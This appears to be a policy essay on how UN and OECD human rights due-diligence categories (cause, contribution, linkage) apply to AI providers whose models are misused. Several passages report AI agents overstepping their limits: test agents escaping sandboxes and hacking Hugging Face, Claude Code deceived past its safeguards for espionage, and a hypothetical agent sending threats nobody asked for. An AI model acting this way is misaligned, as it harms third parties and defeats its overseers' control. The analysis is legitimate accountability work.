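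### The generative AI papers and later UN reports

B-Tech turned to generative AI in 2023, with a paper on responsible development and a taxonomy of human rights risks. The taxonomy is organised by right, including privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child, and gives examples of how generative AI could harm each. Sorting misuse by right can change how serious it looks. A provider that sorts by technique might file the messages to the journalist under spam, while one that sorts by right will see a threat to her safety, an invasion of her privacy and an attempt to silence her. But a provider can't tell from a list of harms whether it contributed to any of them.

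OHCHR's 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council is firmer about end-use than the Principles. It states that technology companies "must anticipate and address" harms related to the use of their products, and explains that most human rights harms from digital technology appear when it is used. Its examples of misuse are an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate employees, and a state that carries out surveillance outside the law. OHCHR also wants a company's most senior level to approve a human rights policy that sets out what the company expects of staff, business partners and others directly linked to its products. It warns that without support from the top, parts of a company may act with no regard for human rights. At an AI provider, for example, the growth team might release a bulk messaging tool before anyone responsible for safety has seen it.

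More recent UN texts extend due diligence across the whole life of an AI system. An OHCHR report, as summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, recommends laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence at every stage, and effective remedies for people harmed by AI. In February 2026 the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called for human rights impact assessments during design, development and deployment (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, UN News).

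UN Global Compact's *HRDD Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026), a guide from the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, divides human rights due diligence by role. Companies that design technology should build in safeguards, those that buy it should look into how it was developed, and those that distribute it should assess how it may affect end-users. An AI provider usually both designs and distributes its model. An API customer buys access to the model and distributes a product built on it, so neither company can leave all of the due diligence to the other.

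Other UN work concentrates on states and institutions. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported on the risks when organisations buy or deploy AI without adequate due diligence. According to ReliefWeb, its members complained that regulation was fragmented and lacked agreed definitions. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR's June 2026 report deals with the duties of states, especially in high-risk public and military uses. This work applies more easily to a police force that buys a surveillance system than to someone who uses a free chatbot to torment a former classmate.

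### Türk's letter of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He would urge companies in the following days to reduce the risks, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). An open letter titled "To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently" followed a week later.

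OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced that their models had broken out of testing environments. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies. Türk welcomed the proposal but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

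*At a watershed moment for AI*, from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of Türk's demands. He asked the leading companies to strengthen existing controls, including automated monitoring of how models behave, and to share what they learn about safeguards and safety incidents. He wanted human rights due diligence to incorporate safety standards agreed across the industry. He also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, until research has made it safe. He said states should make due diligence mandatory, require reports of serious incidents involving AI agents, and arrange independent checks with access to the models.

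Türk was mainly concerned with systems that escape their developers' control, although he also listed disinformation campaigns and surveillance among the harms already happening. He did not discuss the distinction between contribution and linkage, but two of his proposals would affect it. If the industry agreed on safety standards, a provider that ignored them would find it harder to defend its due diligence as adequate. And if companies shared incident reports, a provider could less easily claim not to have known about a particular kind of abuse.

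Türk also insisted that AI systems should have no legal personality and that responsibility for what AI agents do must remain with "identifiable humans". This prevents a company from blaming the software, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility between the person who instructed an agent and the company that supplied it. If that person used a false name, the only identifiable humans may work for the provider, but that alone can't make them responsible for everything the person did.

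### Anonymous users and products with no fixed purpose

The guidance does not settle how to apply the test for contribution when a stranger misuses a general-purpose product. One difficulty is what to compare the product with. A company that customises a product in a way that makes misuse more likely has made it riskier than the standard version, but a general-purpose chatbot is itself the standard version. Every provider facilitates abuse if the comparison is with a world without chatbots, but if the comparison is with competitors, a careless provider does not facilitate abuse as long as the others are equally careless.

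The most sensible way to judge whether a provider facilitated misuse is to compare its model with the same model under reasonable safeguards. Facilitation then depends on the quality of the safeguards, which the due diligence test already covers. So when an anonymous user misuses an ordinary chatbot, and the provider has neither adapted it for that purpose nor encouraged the abuse, the answer under B-Tech's three considerations depends largely on the provider's due diligence.

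It is also unclear how specific the provider's knowledge has to be. A bank can know that a particular dam will displace a particular village. The provider had never heard of the journalist, but it surely knew that some people write threats. If only knowledge of the particular victim or user counted, anonymity would protect providers from nearly every finding of contribution, and they would have reason to learn as little as possible about their users. That standard can't be right, especially since providers choose how much to ask. UN Human Rights expects technology companies to identify where practices driven by their business model create or worsen risks, and offering free accounts that require only an e-mail address is such a practice. These accounts also protect dissidents and abused spouses who have good reason to hide their names, so abolishing them would do harm.

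B-Tech's advice to influence the party doing the harm is equally hard to apply. A provider can write to an API customer, renegotiate the contract or threaten to end it. It can refuse an anonymous user's requests, or slow or close the account, but the user may return within minutes under another name. Nearly all of these measures change the provider's own service. A cap on bulk messages would count as leverage over the user if the provider were only linked to the threats, and as ending its own contribution if it had contributed. The choice of category may therefore matter little for preventing the next campaign, but it matters much more to the journalist, whose claim to a remedy depends on it.

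## Does an anonymous user count as a business relationship?

A company can be directly linked to harm only through a business relationship. Causing and contributing to harm don't require one, because they depend on what the company itself did. If the person who threatened the journalist had no business relationship with the provider, the provider either contributed to the threats or falls outside all three categories. The UN's definition of a business relationship could include one with a private user, but the OECD's generally excludes it.

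### The UN's wording

The commentary on Principle 13, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, refers to entities in a company's "value chain" and any other entity directly linked to its products, but does not define "entity".

The case for counting a chatbot user begins with the word "include", which suggests that the list is open. Nothing in the commentary requires a contract or a payment, so having a free account would not rule a user out. The United Nations guide of 2012 says a value chain includes entities that receive a company's products or services, as well as those that supply it, and a chatbot user plainly receives a service.

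On the other hand, "entity" is an odd word for one person, and Principle 29, on complaints procedures, uses "individuals" for people. The guide's example of medical scans doesn't settle the matter. The scans are linked to the abortions through clinics, which are organisations, so the example doesn't show whether the parents alone could be the link.

### The OECD's exception for consumers

Before the OECD revised its Guidelines in 2023, business groups and campaigners disagreed about how far due diligence extended to a company's customers. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, objected to "sell-side due diligence" (checks on what happens to a product after sale) in its *Comments on the proposed changes to the OECD MNE Guidelines* (2022). It considered this a new concept that went beyond existing standards, and could not see why or how far companies should account for end-use. *Downstream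 due diligence* (2023), a civil society briefing, argued instead that the OECD Guidelines and the UN Principles had covered the whole value chain since 2011, and that opponents were trying to take the discussion back a decade.

The campaigners largely won the argument about customers that are organisations. In paragraph 17 of its commentary on general policies, the OECD (2023) counts entities that "receive, license, buy or use" a company's products as business relationships, even if the company has no contract with them. But it does not generally count relationships with individual consumers, meaning people acting for purposes "unrelated to a business, commercial, or governmental activity". It adds that a company can still contribute to harm these consumers cause.

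Commentators have stressed different halves of that sentence. The International Bar Association's *Updated OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* presents the exception as a clarification and mentions contribution in brackets. Cambridge University Press's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* leaves out the exception and emphasises that companies can contribute to harm by individual users. Both are accurate, but a provider's lawyer would probably quote the first and the journalist's lawyer the second.

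The exception depends on the user's purpose, so it doesn't matter whether the user pays. A student with an expensive subscription is a consumer, but a self-employed debt collector who uses a free account to frighten debtors is not, even though he is also a natural person. Crime for profit is harder to classify. A gang that runs romance scams from a rented office is engaged in commercial activity, even though it is illegal. A teenager who blackmails one classmate with a fake nude probably isn't, even if he asks for money. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the OECD gives no examples.

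The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI is less clear, because in several places it names users or end-users alongside suppliers and customers as business relationships without mentioning the exception for consumers. But the OECD reserves the guidance's "users" group for enterprises, and OECD Watch gives banks, hospitals and universities as examples, so the wording doesn't appear to cover every account holder. The OECD also envisages that a company might be linked to harm caused by "hundreds or thousands of business relationships" using its AI system, which seems too low a number to include everyone with a chatbot account.

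The guidance includes individuals among the types of user to consider when a company looks for risks. The most consistent reading is that a provider should consider private misusers in its risk assessment but need not treat them as business relationships.

### The gap this leaves

Suppose the sender hated the journalist for personal reasons, and the provider's safeguards were sound enough that it did not contribute to the threats. On the OECD's reading, the provider was not directly linked to them either, because the sender was a consumer.

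BSR calls the remaining category "not linked" and says that most companies that do not use generative AI belong there. So the provider whose model wrote several hundred threats would have the same responsibility towards the journalist as those companies.

The gap is narrower than this comparison suggests. Under paragraph 20 of the commentary, due diligence on a product should take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the OECD does not limit this to misuse by parties with which the provider has a business relationship. A provider therefore can't ignore private users and then deny responsibility after harm occurs. Due diligence requires it to look for the risk and act on it.

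If an anonymous user does not count as a business relationship, the main loss is the provider's duty to use its leverage after good safeguards have failed. Suppose the journalist asks the provider to help her get the threats taken down from a social network. A provider directly linked to the harm should at least consider what it could do, while one outside all three categories could simply express sympathy and refer her to the police.

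The journalist would also have fewer arguments to make before a National Contact Point. If it concluded that the safeguards had been reasonable, her claim that the provider contributed to the harm would fail, and she could not ask for the provider's help on the ground that it was directly linked to the harm.

### BSR's wider reading

BSR would call this provider directly linked, like the developer in its 2025 guide to risk mitigation whose chatbot is jailbroken for a disinformation campaign. That example does not necessarily conflict with the OECD's exception for consumers, because disinformation campaigns are often the work of governments, political consultancies or firms that sell fake followers. If the bad actors in the example worked for an intelligence service, the OECD too would say the developer had a business relationship with that service.

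The conflict is clearer in BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), which accompanies the guide. It divides the value chain into suppliers of data, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), downstream developers, deployers, and individual users, including ordinary consumers. It defines direct linkage as arising from business relationships "including with users". Under this definition, the provider is linked to the threats even if the sender acted purely out of spite.

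BSR thanks the UN's B-Tech Project for its input on the assessment, as well as individuals at the OECD, OpenAI and Google. The document therefore carries some weight as the view of people who work on the question, but the acknowledgements don't show that those thanked endorse it. The OECD's exception, by contrast, is part of the commentary on Guidelines that governments have committed to promoting.

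BSR's main reason is that companies in the generative AI value chain will generally be "at least directly linked to harm", because each makes an essential contribution to the final product. This is a good reason to link a data supplier to a faulty chatbot, but a less convincing one to link a provider to a user's crime, since a user normally consumes the product and does not help to make it. This distinction is less clear for a chatbot, because the user's prompt and the provider's model together produce each answer. For example, the sender typed in the details about the journalist's family, and the model turned them into threats.

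### Which reading suits a chatbot?

The OECD's exception makes sense given what a company is supposed to do about a business relationship. The methods of influence the OECD lists include training, contract terms, commercial incentives and conditions that suppliers must meet before they are hired. All of these presuppose an organisation with managers and something to lose. A provider can ask a bank to adopt a policy against misusing its model, and the bank has its own responsibility to respect human rights, but these methods are unsuited to an individual such as a stalker. BSR also treats users differently from organisations. It tells them to avoid misuse but makes no formal recommendations to them, reasoning that the UN Principles concern governments and companies.

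Another worry is that linkage would become automatic. If every user is a business relationship, a provider with hundreds of millions of users is linked to every human rights impact that any of them causes with its model, such as a death threat. Minor harms would probably not count, but a great many others would. The category would then do little to distinguish one provider from another. The OECD also insists that responsibility should not shift from whoever caused the harm to a company with which they have a relationship, and linking the provider every time might lead people to overlook the user who caused the harm.

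This worry is easy to exaggerate, because being linked to an abuse doesn't oblige a provider to do very much. A provider could accept that it was linked to a million minor abuses and still devote most of its effort to the few thousand that endanger someone.

The better argument for BSR's reading is that the provider of a hosted chatbot, unlike most sellers of consumer goods, has continuing contact with its users. It sets their terms of use, receives every prompt, produces every answer on its own servers and can refuse the next request. In some respects this is a closer relationship than a manufacturer has with a factory three tiers down its supply chain, which the OECD counts as a business relationship. If linkage is meant to encourage companies to use their influence, it seems perverse to exclude users over whom a provider has a good deal of it.

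For a complaint under the OECD Guidelines, the exception probably means that an anonymous user is not a business relationship. The word "generally" might allow an office to treat users of hosted services as a special case, but nothing in the commentary suggests that governments intended this. Under the UN Principles the question is still open, and BSR's reading is more sensible for a chatbot that the provider runs itself. Under that reading, the careful provider would be expected to keep helping after its safeguards had failed, but would not have to pay for a stranger's crime. Under either reading, the journalist would have to show that the provider had contributed to the harm to get compensation from it, and she could show this in the same way.

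### The provider's own chatbot

When someone uses the provider's own chatbot, no other company comes between the user and the model, so the only relationship in question is between the provider and the user. BSR, for example, describes OpenAI as a data supplier, model developer, application developer and deployer in the case of ChatGPT. If the user is a private individual, the OECD's exception applies directly, and the provider either contributes to the harm or falls outside the categories.

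In paragraph 24 of its commentary, the OECD recognises that a company may be less able to monitor or influence what happens after it has provided a service or sold a product. It says that preventive steps before and at the point of sale may be particularly important in such cases.

A chatbot provider delivers its service with each answer rather than at a single point of sale, so it has a chance to prevent misuse each time the sender asks for another threat. But its influence over a message ends when the sender copies the text into an e-mail. Closing the account in the second week might have stopped most of the threats if the sender had come back each evening for another batch, but it would have stopped none if he had generated them all in one afternoon and sent them over several weeks.

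### An API customer's product

An API customer adds at least one company to the chain, and often more. In a fictional example from BSR, a lab offers its model through an API to a software firm called SoftCo. SoftCo uses the model to build an app that summarises video meetings, then sells the app through an online marketplace. A pharmaceutical company, Z Corp, buys the app for its employees.

Under the OECD's definition, the lab has a direct business relationship with SoftCo and an indirect one with Z Corp, although Z Corp may not know whose model it is using. The employees are natural persons, but they use the app for business purposes. If Z Corp's managers used the app to summarise secretly recorded calls between union members, the lab would be at least directly linked to the harm.

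Now suppose that SoftCo also sells the app to the public, and a man uses it to summarise recordings of his wife's private calls. The OECD's 2026 guidance defines linkage by the relationship between the harm and a company's products "through another entity". Although the man is a consumer, the lab's model reached him through another entity, SoftCo, so the lab might seem to be linked to the harm.

Oddly, this would mean that if SoftCo's safeguards were sound, it would be outside all three categories because the man it sold the app to is a consumer, while the lab, which is further away and has never heard of him, would be linked. It makes more sense to link the lab only if the company in the middle is itself involved in the harm. If SoftCo had advertised the app to suspicious husbands, it would have contributed to the spying, and the lab would be linked through SoftCo. If SoftCo had been careful,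 the lab would also be outside the categories, unless the lab had contributed in some other way. The OECD does not spell this out, but it fits the expectation that a linked company should influence the entity that caused the harm.

The same reasoning applies to the app that imitates a user's friends. The men who use it to find women in hiding are private individuals, so the provider has no business relationship with them under the OECD's exception. But the provider does have one with the app's maker, whose product makes the impersonation easy and who left it unchanged after the charity's warnings. The provider is linked to the harm through the maker, whether or not the men count as a business relationship.

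A provider has influence over an API customer for as long as the customer depends on the provider's servers. The OECD suggests that, after a sale, companies consider restricting essential services such as updates, customer support or the running of servers. This is a serious threat to an API customer, because an app built on the provider's model may stop working as soon as access ends.

The provider has less influence over the people who use the app. According to BSR, the developers of foundation models are several layers removed from individual users and may see little of what others do with their models. When an app is sold through resellers, even its developer may have no contact with the organisation that deploys it. The provider may also have good reason to leave some safeguards to the API customer, which knows what its app is for. BSR points out that "I will kill you" is unacceptable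 from an educational chatbot for children but may be fine in a tool for writing fiction.

### Downloaded weights

With an open-weight model, the provider may have no dealings with the user. The user needs no account with the provider, sends it no prompts and may have downloaded the model from a third party.

BSR notes that open models in effect allow users to become downstream developers, because they can modify the model and pass it on. A woman who downloads a model to illustrate her own short stories is a consumer and falls under the OECD's exception. If she adapts the model and sells the result as an app, she is acting commercially, and the provider has a business relationship with her even if they have never been in contact. This is because paragraph 17 extends beyond contractual relationships and covers entities that merely "use" a product.

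One example is so-called undressing apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. BSR reports that these apps became much more widely available after the release of open-source image models, and that bad actors modified such models, including Stable Diffusion, to remove the safeguards against this use and against generating child sexual abuse material. Stability AI made Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model, but did not make the apps.

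A company might sell an undressing app that runs on a modified copy of Stable Diffusion, and a man might use it on a photograph of a colleague and send the result round the office. He is a consumer, so on the OECD's reading Stability AI has no business relationship with him. But the app's maker is a business that uses Stability AI's model. BSR says the developer of such an app may itself cause the harm, because the app violates people's privacy and dignity even when customers use it as intended. Stability AI is therefore at least directly linked to the harm through the app's maker. It might also have contributed, depending on the safeguards it built in and how it released the model.

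Now suppose the man has some technical skill. He downloads the same model, removes the safeguards himself and makes the same picture at home. The colleague suffers the same humiliation, and Stability AI has done what it did before. But no business stands between the company and the man, so on the OECD's reading the company is no longer linked to the harm and is involved only if it contributed. On BSR's reading, it would be linked in both cases.

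A provider can't convincingly claim that a modified model is no longer its product when someone has only stripped out the safeguards, because the ability to produce a realistic body still comes from the original model. The claim gets stronger as others contribute more to the modified model. If an app's maker combined several companies' models and retrained the result on its own collection of pictures, it might be hard to say whose product had made the fake nude possible.

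Paragraph 24 applies most directly to open weights, where release takes the place of the point of sale and largely ends the provider's influence over the model. BSR says a developer can do almost nothing to reduce the risk once others have downloaded a model or re-released a modified version. Licence terms may not help much, since the OECD acknowledges that they can be hard to enforce for systems anyone can download. Any serious attempt to prevent undressing apps therefore has to come before release.

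Stability AI may still have some influence through other companies. An app needs somewhere to advertise, a way to take payment and usually a website or an app store. The OECD encourages companies to cooperate with others when their own leverage is weak, so Stability AI could ask an app store to remove an undressing app that Stability AI can't switch off itself. It could do little about the man at home, because his computer may be the only one involved until he sends the result to someone.

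### Users who act for a state or a business

The OECD's exception protects a provider only when the user acts privately. A police officer who has a chatbot compile files on peaceful protesters is using it for governmental activity, and a public relations firm's employee who has it invent grassroots support for a mine is using it for commercial activity. In both cases an organisation is using the provider's product, and the provider has a business relationship with that organisation. The UN text leads to the same result, since the commentary on Principle 13 expressly covers state entities directly linked to a company's products.

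Even a provider with good safeguards is therefore linked to these abuses. The OECD's 2026 guidance describes a company that gives a university access to an AI system for monitoring workers, supposedly for a productivity study. The university also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the company did not substantially facilitate the abuse, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested that the university was a risky customer. The OECD does not name the category that applies, but it must be linkage, because the university is an organisation that uses the company's product. If a man had used the same system to watch his wife, none of the categories would have applied to the company.

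Like the OECD, the European Union's AI Act separates private from professional use. The OECD notes that the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. However, the Act deals with legal obligations and does not cover whether a provider is linked to harm.

Some users are hard to classify. A landlord who threatens a tenant to get her out of a flat is probably acting commercially, even if he also dislikes her. A police officer who uses his work account to track a former girlfriend has a private aim, which makes him look like a consumer. But the police force is still a customer and can discipline him, so it would be reasonable to expect the provider to raise the matter with the force. An unpaid volunteer who makes fake videos for a political party is harder still to classify, because party politics is neither business nor government.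 If the party asked for the videos, it is a non-state entity that uses the product through its volunteer. If he made them on his own initiative, he is probably a consumer.

### When the provider can't tell who the user is

Anonymity does not itself decide the category, because a private user who registers with a passport is still a consumer and an intelligence officer using a false name is still acting for a state. But the two accounts may look alike, since a jealous neighbour and a government agent could use much the same words to ask a model to write threats to the same journalist.

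Suppose the police later discover that a property company paid the sender because the journalist had been investigating its chairman. The provider then had a business relationship with the company all along, through a person it knew only as an e-mail address. The discovery doesn't change how good the provider's safeguards were, but on the OECD's reading it moves the provider from outside the categories to being directly linked. If the company has a business subscription to the model, the provider can also demand an explanation and threaten to end the contract, which it could never do with an unknown individual.

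Until such a discovery, the OECD's reading gives providers a reason not to ask who their users are. A provider that doesn't check can keep assuming that they are private individuals, whereas learning that an account belongs to a ministry would give it a business relationship it has to deal with. The journalist would struggle to prove who is behind an account, because she has only the messages, while the provider holds the account records, payment details and prompts.

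The category should depend on who the user was, even if the provider did not know. Otherwise a state could have its agents counted as consumers by signing them up under false names. But a provider still has to decide what to do without knowing who a user is, and it can't check every user's identity without endangering the people who need to hide theirs.

A workable answer is for the provider to investigate accounts when a pattern of serious abuse suggests an organisation, and to leave its other users anonymous. Dozens of accounts that attack the same journalist during office hours, or that pay with the same card, are unlikely to belong to one angry reader. This approach would miss some agents and hired harassers, probably including a lone professional with a single free account. On BSR's reading, the provider would be linked to the harm whether or not it investigated, so it would gain nothing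 by choosing not to.

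## Can the provider be the cause when its model produces the harmful output?

One argument that the provider caused the harm, rather than only contributing to it, is that its model wrote the harmful text. The person who threatened the journalist supplied her articles and a few facts about her family, and the model wrote every threat. A social network, by contrast, carries text that its users write.

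### Hosting and generating

Lawyers in the United States already argue about this difference under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from civil liability for what other people post. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives the example of a user's post inciting violence, for which Meta would generally not be liable. But according to the legal site Lawfare, the protection covers information that someone else provided, and the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider.

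A company whose model writes the text seems to fit that description. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to the magazine Reason. His co-author, Senator Ron Wyden, has said the same of the chatbot Grok, Gizmodo reports. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, disagrees, arguing that models mostly transform users' input and repeat information available elsewhere, much as a hosting service does. That argument fits a model that corrects someone's spelling, but not one that writes several hundred new threats.

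Even if Cox and Wyden are right, that does not show that the provider is the cause in the sense of the UN Guiding Principles, because a company can lose Section 230 protection even if it created only part of the content. The Regulatory Review concludes that neither the user nor the chatbot is solely responsible for what a chatbot writes. When two parties produce something harmful between them, it is a standard case of contribution.

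### When the output is itself the violation

The threats didn't harm the journalist until someone sent them. But a real woman arguably loses some of her privacy and dignity as soon as the model produces a fake nude of her, even if the man who asked for it never shows it to anyone. If a photo studio had made the same picture to order, few people would say it had merely helped its customer.

One objection is that a company causes harm only if its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. A provider whose model responds only to prompts seems not to meet this test, since nothing happens to the woman until someone uploads her photograph. On this view, the provider has only contributed to the harm, because it took both the model and the prompt to bring it about.

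BSR applies this reasoning even to child sexual abuse material. If a developer puts no safety filters on its chatbot and users create such material with it, BSR says the developer has contributed to the harm. It reaches the same conclusion about a general-purpose image app with no safeguards against nude pictures of real people.

But the need for a prompt can't be the whole explanation. An undressing app also does nothing until a customer uploads a photograph, yet BSR considers its developer a likely cause of the harm. A restaurant that turns people away because of their race can't discriminate until they come to the door. Strictly speaking, no company's conduct is enough by itself to cause harm, so the test must treat some conditions as background.

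The undressing app does harm in its ordinary use. The customer chooses the victim, but the developer has already decided what the app will do to her. With a general-purpose model, the harmful purpose comes from the user. The most sensible reading of the test is therefore that a provider causes harm when its product does harm in ordinary use, without a user having to supply the harmful purpose.

A German court has made a similar distinction in copyright law. In November 2025 the Regional Court Munich I ruled for GEMA, which manages music rights, in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the output depended on their prompts. The court disagreed. According to the law firm BananaIP's summary of the ruling, the operator controls what the model produces in response to simple prompts, but may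 lose that control to a user who provokes the output. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

Copyright law has its own rules about who is responsible, but the distinction between output a user did not want and output a user worked to get is useful here. Suppose a fan asks for a poster of a named singer and the model returns a picture of her topless. The fan did not want this, so the provider caused the violation. But if someone keeps rewording a request until it gets past the filter, the provider may have only supplied a well-protected product.

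The case is harder to classify when a man types a plain request for a nude picture of his colleague and gets one at once. His prompt is simple, so on the Munich court's reasoning the operator would probably still be in control. But the man decided to violate her privacy, and the provider's product violated no one's privacy until he asked. Contribution describes the provider's role better than causation, although its part in the harm is very large.

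### Why most guidance would call it contribution

BSR expects most disputes about generative AI to be over contribution and linkage, partly because several companies usually shape a product. If a model repeats racial stereotypes, the fault may lie with the data supplier, the model's developer, the maker of the app or all of them, so a developer is less likely to cause the harm alone. This reason is weak for a provider that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it. Such a provider is also a deployer, and BSR says that "deployers or users" are the most likely to cause harm when people use generative AI.

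A better reason is that if generating the harmful output always counted as causing the harm, every successful jailbreak would make the provider the cause, no matter what safeguards it had in place.

A contributor can be responsible for most of a harm, so the term can fit even a company whose model wrote every word. The journalist would also lose little if the provider were classed as a contributor rather than the cause, because a company should help to remedy a harm in either case. The main difference is that the OECD expects a contributor to remedy its own contribution, which may be less than the whole harm.

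### Company V: causing without a malicious user

The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI includes an example of a company causing harm. The fictional Company V has developed and offers to the public a generative model that produces text, audio and video from prompts. It trained the model on data scraped from public sources and on private information that users gave when they subscribed or typed into their prompts. The company has no effective way of telling users about this and does not prevent the model from leaking private data in its answers. The OECD concludes that Company V is causing the harm to people's privacy.

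The OECD seems to accept that Company V can cause harm even though its model, like any other, responds only when prompted. For example, a student might ask for a sample letter to a landlord and receive one containing a stranger's real name and address. The student has done nothing wrong. The company chose to collect the stranger's details, train on them and leave them unprotected, so ordinary use was enough to expose them.

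Part of the harm happens without any prompt, because Company V has already used people's private information without properly telling them. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court found that OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics both when they memorised them and when they delivered them to a user.

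If a malicious user is involved, the same piece of data can put Company V in two categories. Suppose a man suspects that the model has learned his former wife's new address, questions it until he gets the address, and goes to her door. Company V caused her loss of privacy when it trained on her details without telling her and left them where anyone might find them. But the man chose to go to her door, so Company V contributed to her fear rather than caused it.

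### Does it matter how much of the work the model did?

Unlike a model that only produces text and pictures, an AI agent can also run programs and use other people's services for hours with little supervision. Its provider may be tempted to treat it as a separate party.

After its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held in 2024 that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, according to The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026). The case was about money, not human rights, but the same answer suits the Guiding Principles, because a company contributes to harm that another party does, and its own software is not another party.

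Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how attackers used deception to get round the safeguards of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and directed it as an agent for espionage. They tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believes with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

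The spies look more like the cause than Anthropic does, even though its model did most of the work, because they chose the targets, built the system that used the model and gave it further direction when it came back to them. Similarly, a burglar who tells a removal firm that his neighbour's house is his own, and has the firm empty it, commits the burglary even if he never lifts a box, because he supplied the purpose and deceived the removal men about it.

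The model's share of the work does matter to the size of the provider's contribution. Under the OECD Guidelines a contribution must be substantial, and work that would have taken a team of people vast amounts of time is not trivial. A larger share also gives the provider more activity to notice. At the peak of the campaign the attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several a second, whereas a spy who wants one piece of advice may send a single ordinary-looking message.

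Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. A state-sponsored group is not a private consumer, so Anthropic had a business relationship with it even on the OECD's narrow reading. Anthropic was therefore at least directly linked to any harm to people whose private data the attackers took. Whether it also contributed depends on how good its safeguards were before the campaign began, which the 80–90% figure does not measure.

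### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when its agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside user had misused the models. The broadcaster KQED explains that OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks but had not told them to break into another company. The agents were operating under reduced safeguards and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company described their behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

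Human choices still lay behind the break-in. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a way of tracing such choices proposed by Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis. He looks at the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after deployment. OpenAI made all of these choices in the Hugging Face case, whereas in the espionage campaign the instructions came from the attackers.

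OpenAI therefore looks like the cause of the break-in, and its omissions support that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed.

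California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The suit is under state law and will not decide which UN category applies. OpenAI's reply would not help it under the UN categories either, because having the same problem does not make other labs a party to this break-in.

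Weaknesses in other companies' systems do not reduce OpenAI from a cause to a contributor, even though the agents needed them. A burglar who needs a weak lock still causes the burglary, even if the locksmith made a mistake. OpenAI can also have caused the break-in without wanting it, since the test for causing does not require intent.

A more serious difficulty is whether anyone suffered an adverse human rights impact. Hugging Face is a company, so an attack on its servers harms human rights only if it affects people, for example by exposing their private information. OpenAI may therefore have caused a fairly small human rights impact, while Anthropic may have been only linked to a more serious one.

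The two cases fall into different categories because of who supplied the harmful purpose, not because the model's share of the work rose from 90% to 100%. Agents will also produce cases in between. Suppose a businessman asks a provider's agent to persuade the journalist to correct an article about him. He expects a polite letter, but the agent finds out where her daughter goes to school and sends a threat that mentions the school. His request was legitimate, so the provider is much closer to having caused this threat than the ones the anonymous sender asked for. If he then reads the threat and lets the agent send more, the later threats also depend on his decision, and the provider has contributed to them.

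## When should a provider have foreseen the misuse?

When someone misuses a general-purpose model, the provider's category often depends on how it dealt with risks that it knew about or should have known about. Whether it should have known about a risk is harder to judge than whether it did know, because the answer depends on what the provider could reasonably have expected.

### The OECD's test

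In paragraph 20 of its 2023 commentary, the OECD asks companies to consider the "known or reasonably foreseeable circumstances" in which a product might lead to harm. These include ordinary use and "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse". Foreseeability therefore determines which harms belong in a company's risk assessment, but the OECD does not suggest that a company contributes to every harm it could have foreseen.

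The OECD repeats this wording in its 2026 guidance on AI and gives two examples of foreseeable harm. In one, there are numerous reports of bad actors misusing AI systems with similar functions. In the other, 20% of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content. The first example concerns other companies' products, so a new provider can't excuse itself by saying that nobody has misused its own model yet. The OECD also lists sources of such information, including public incident databases, court cases, civil society reports and complaints. A provider should at least know what it would have learned from them.

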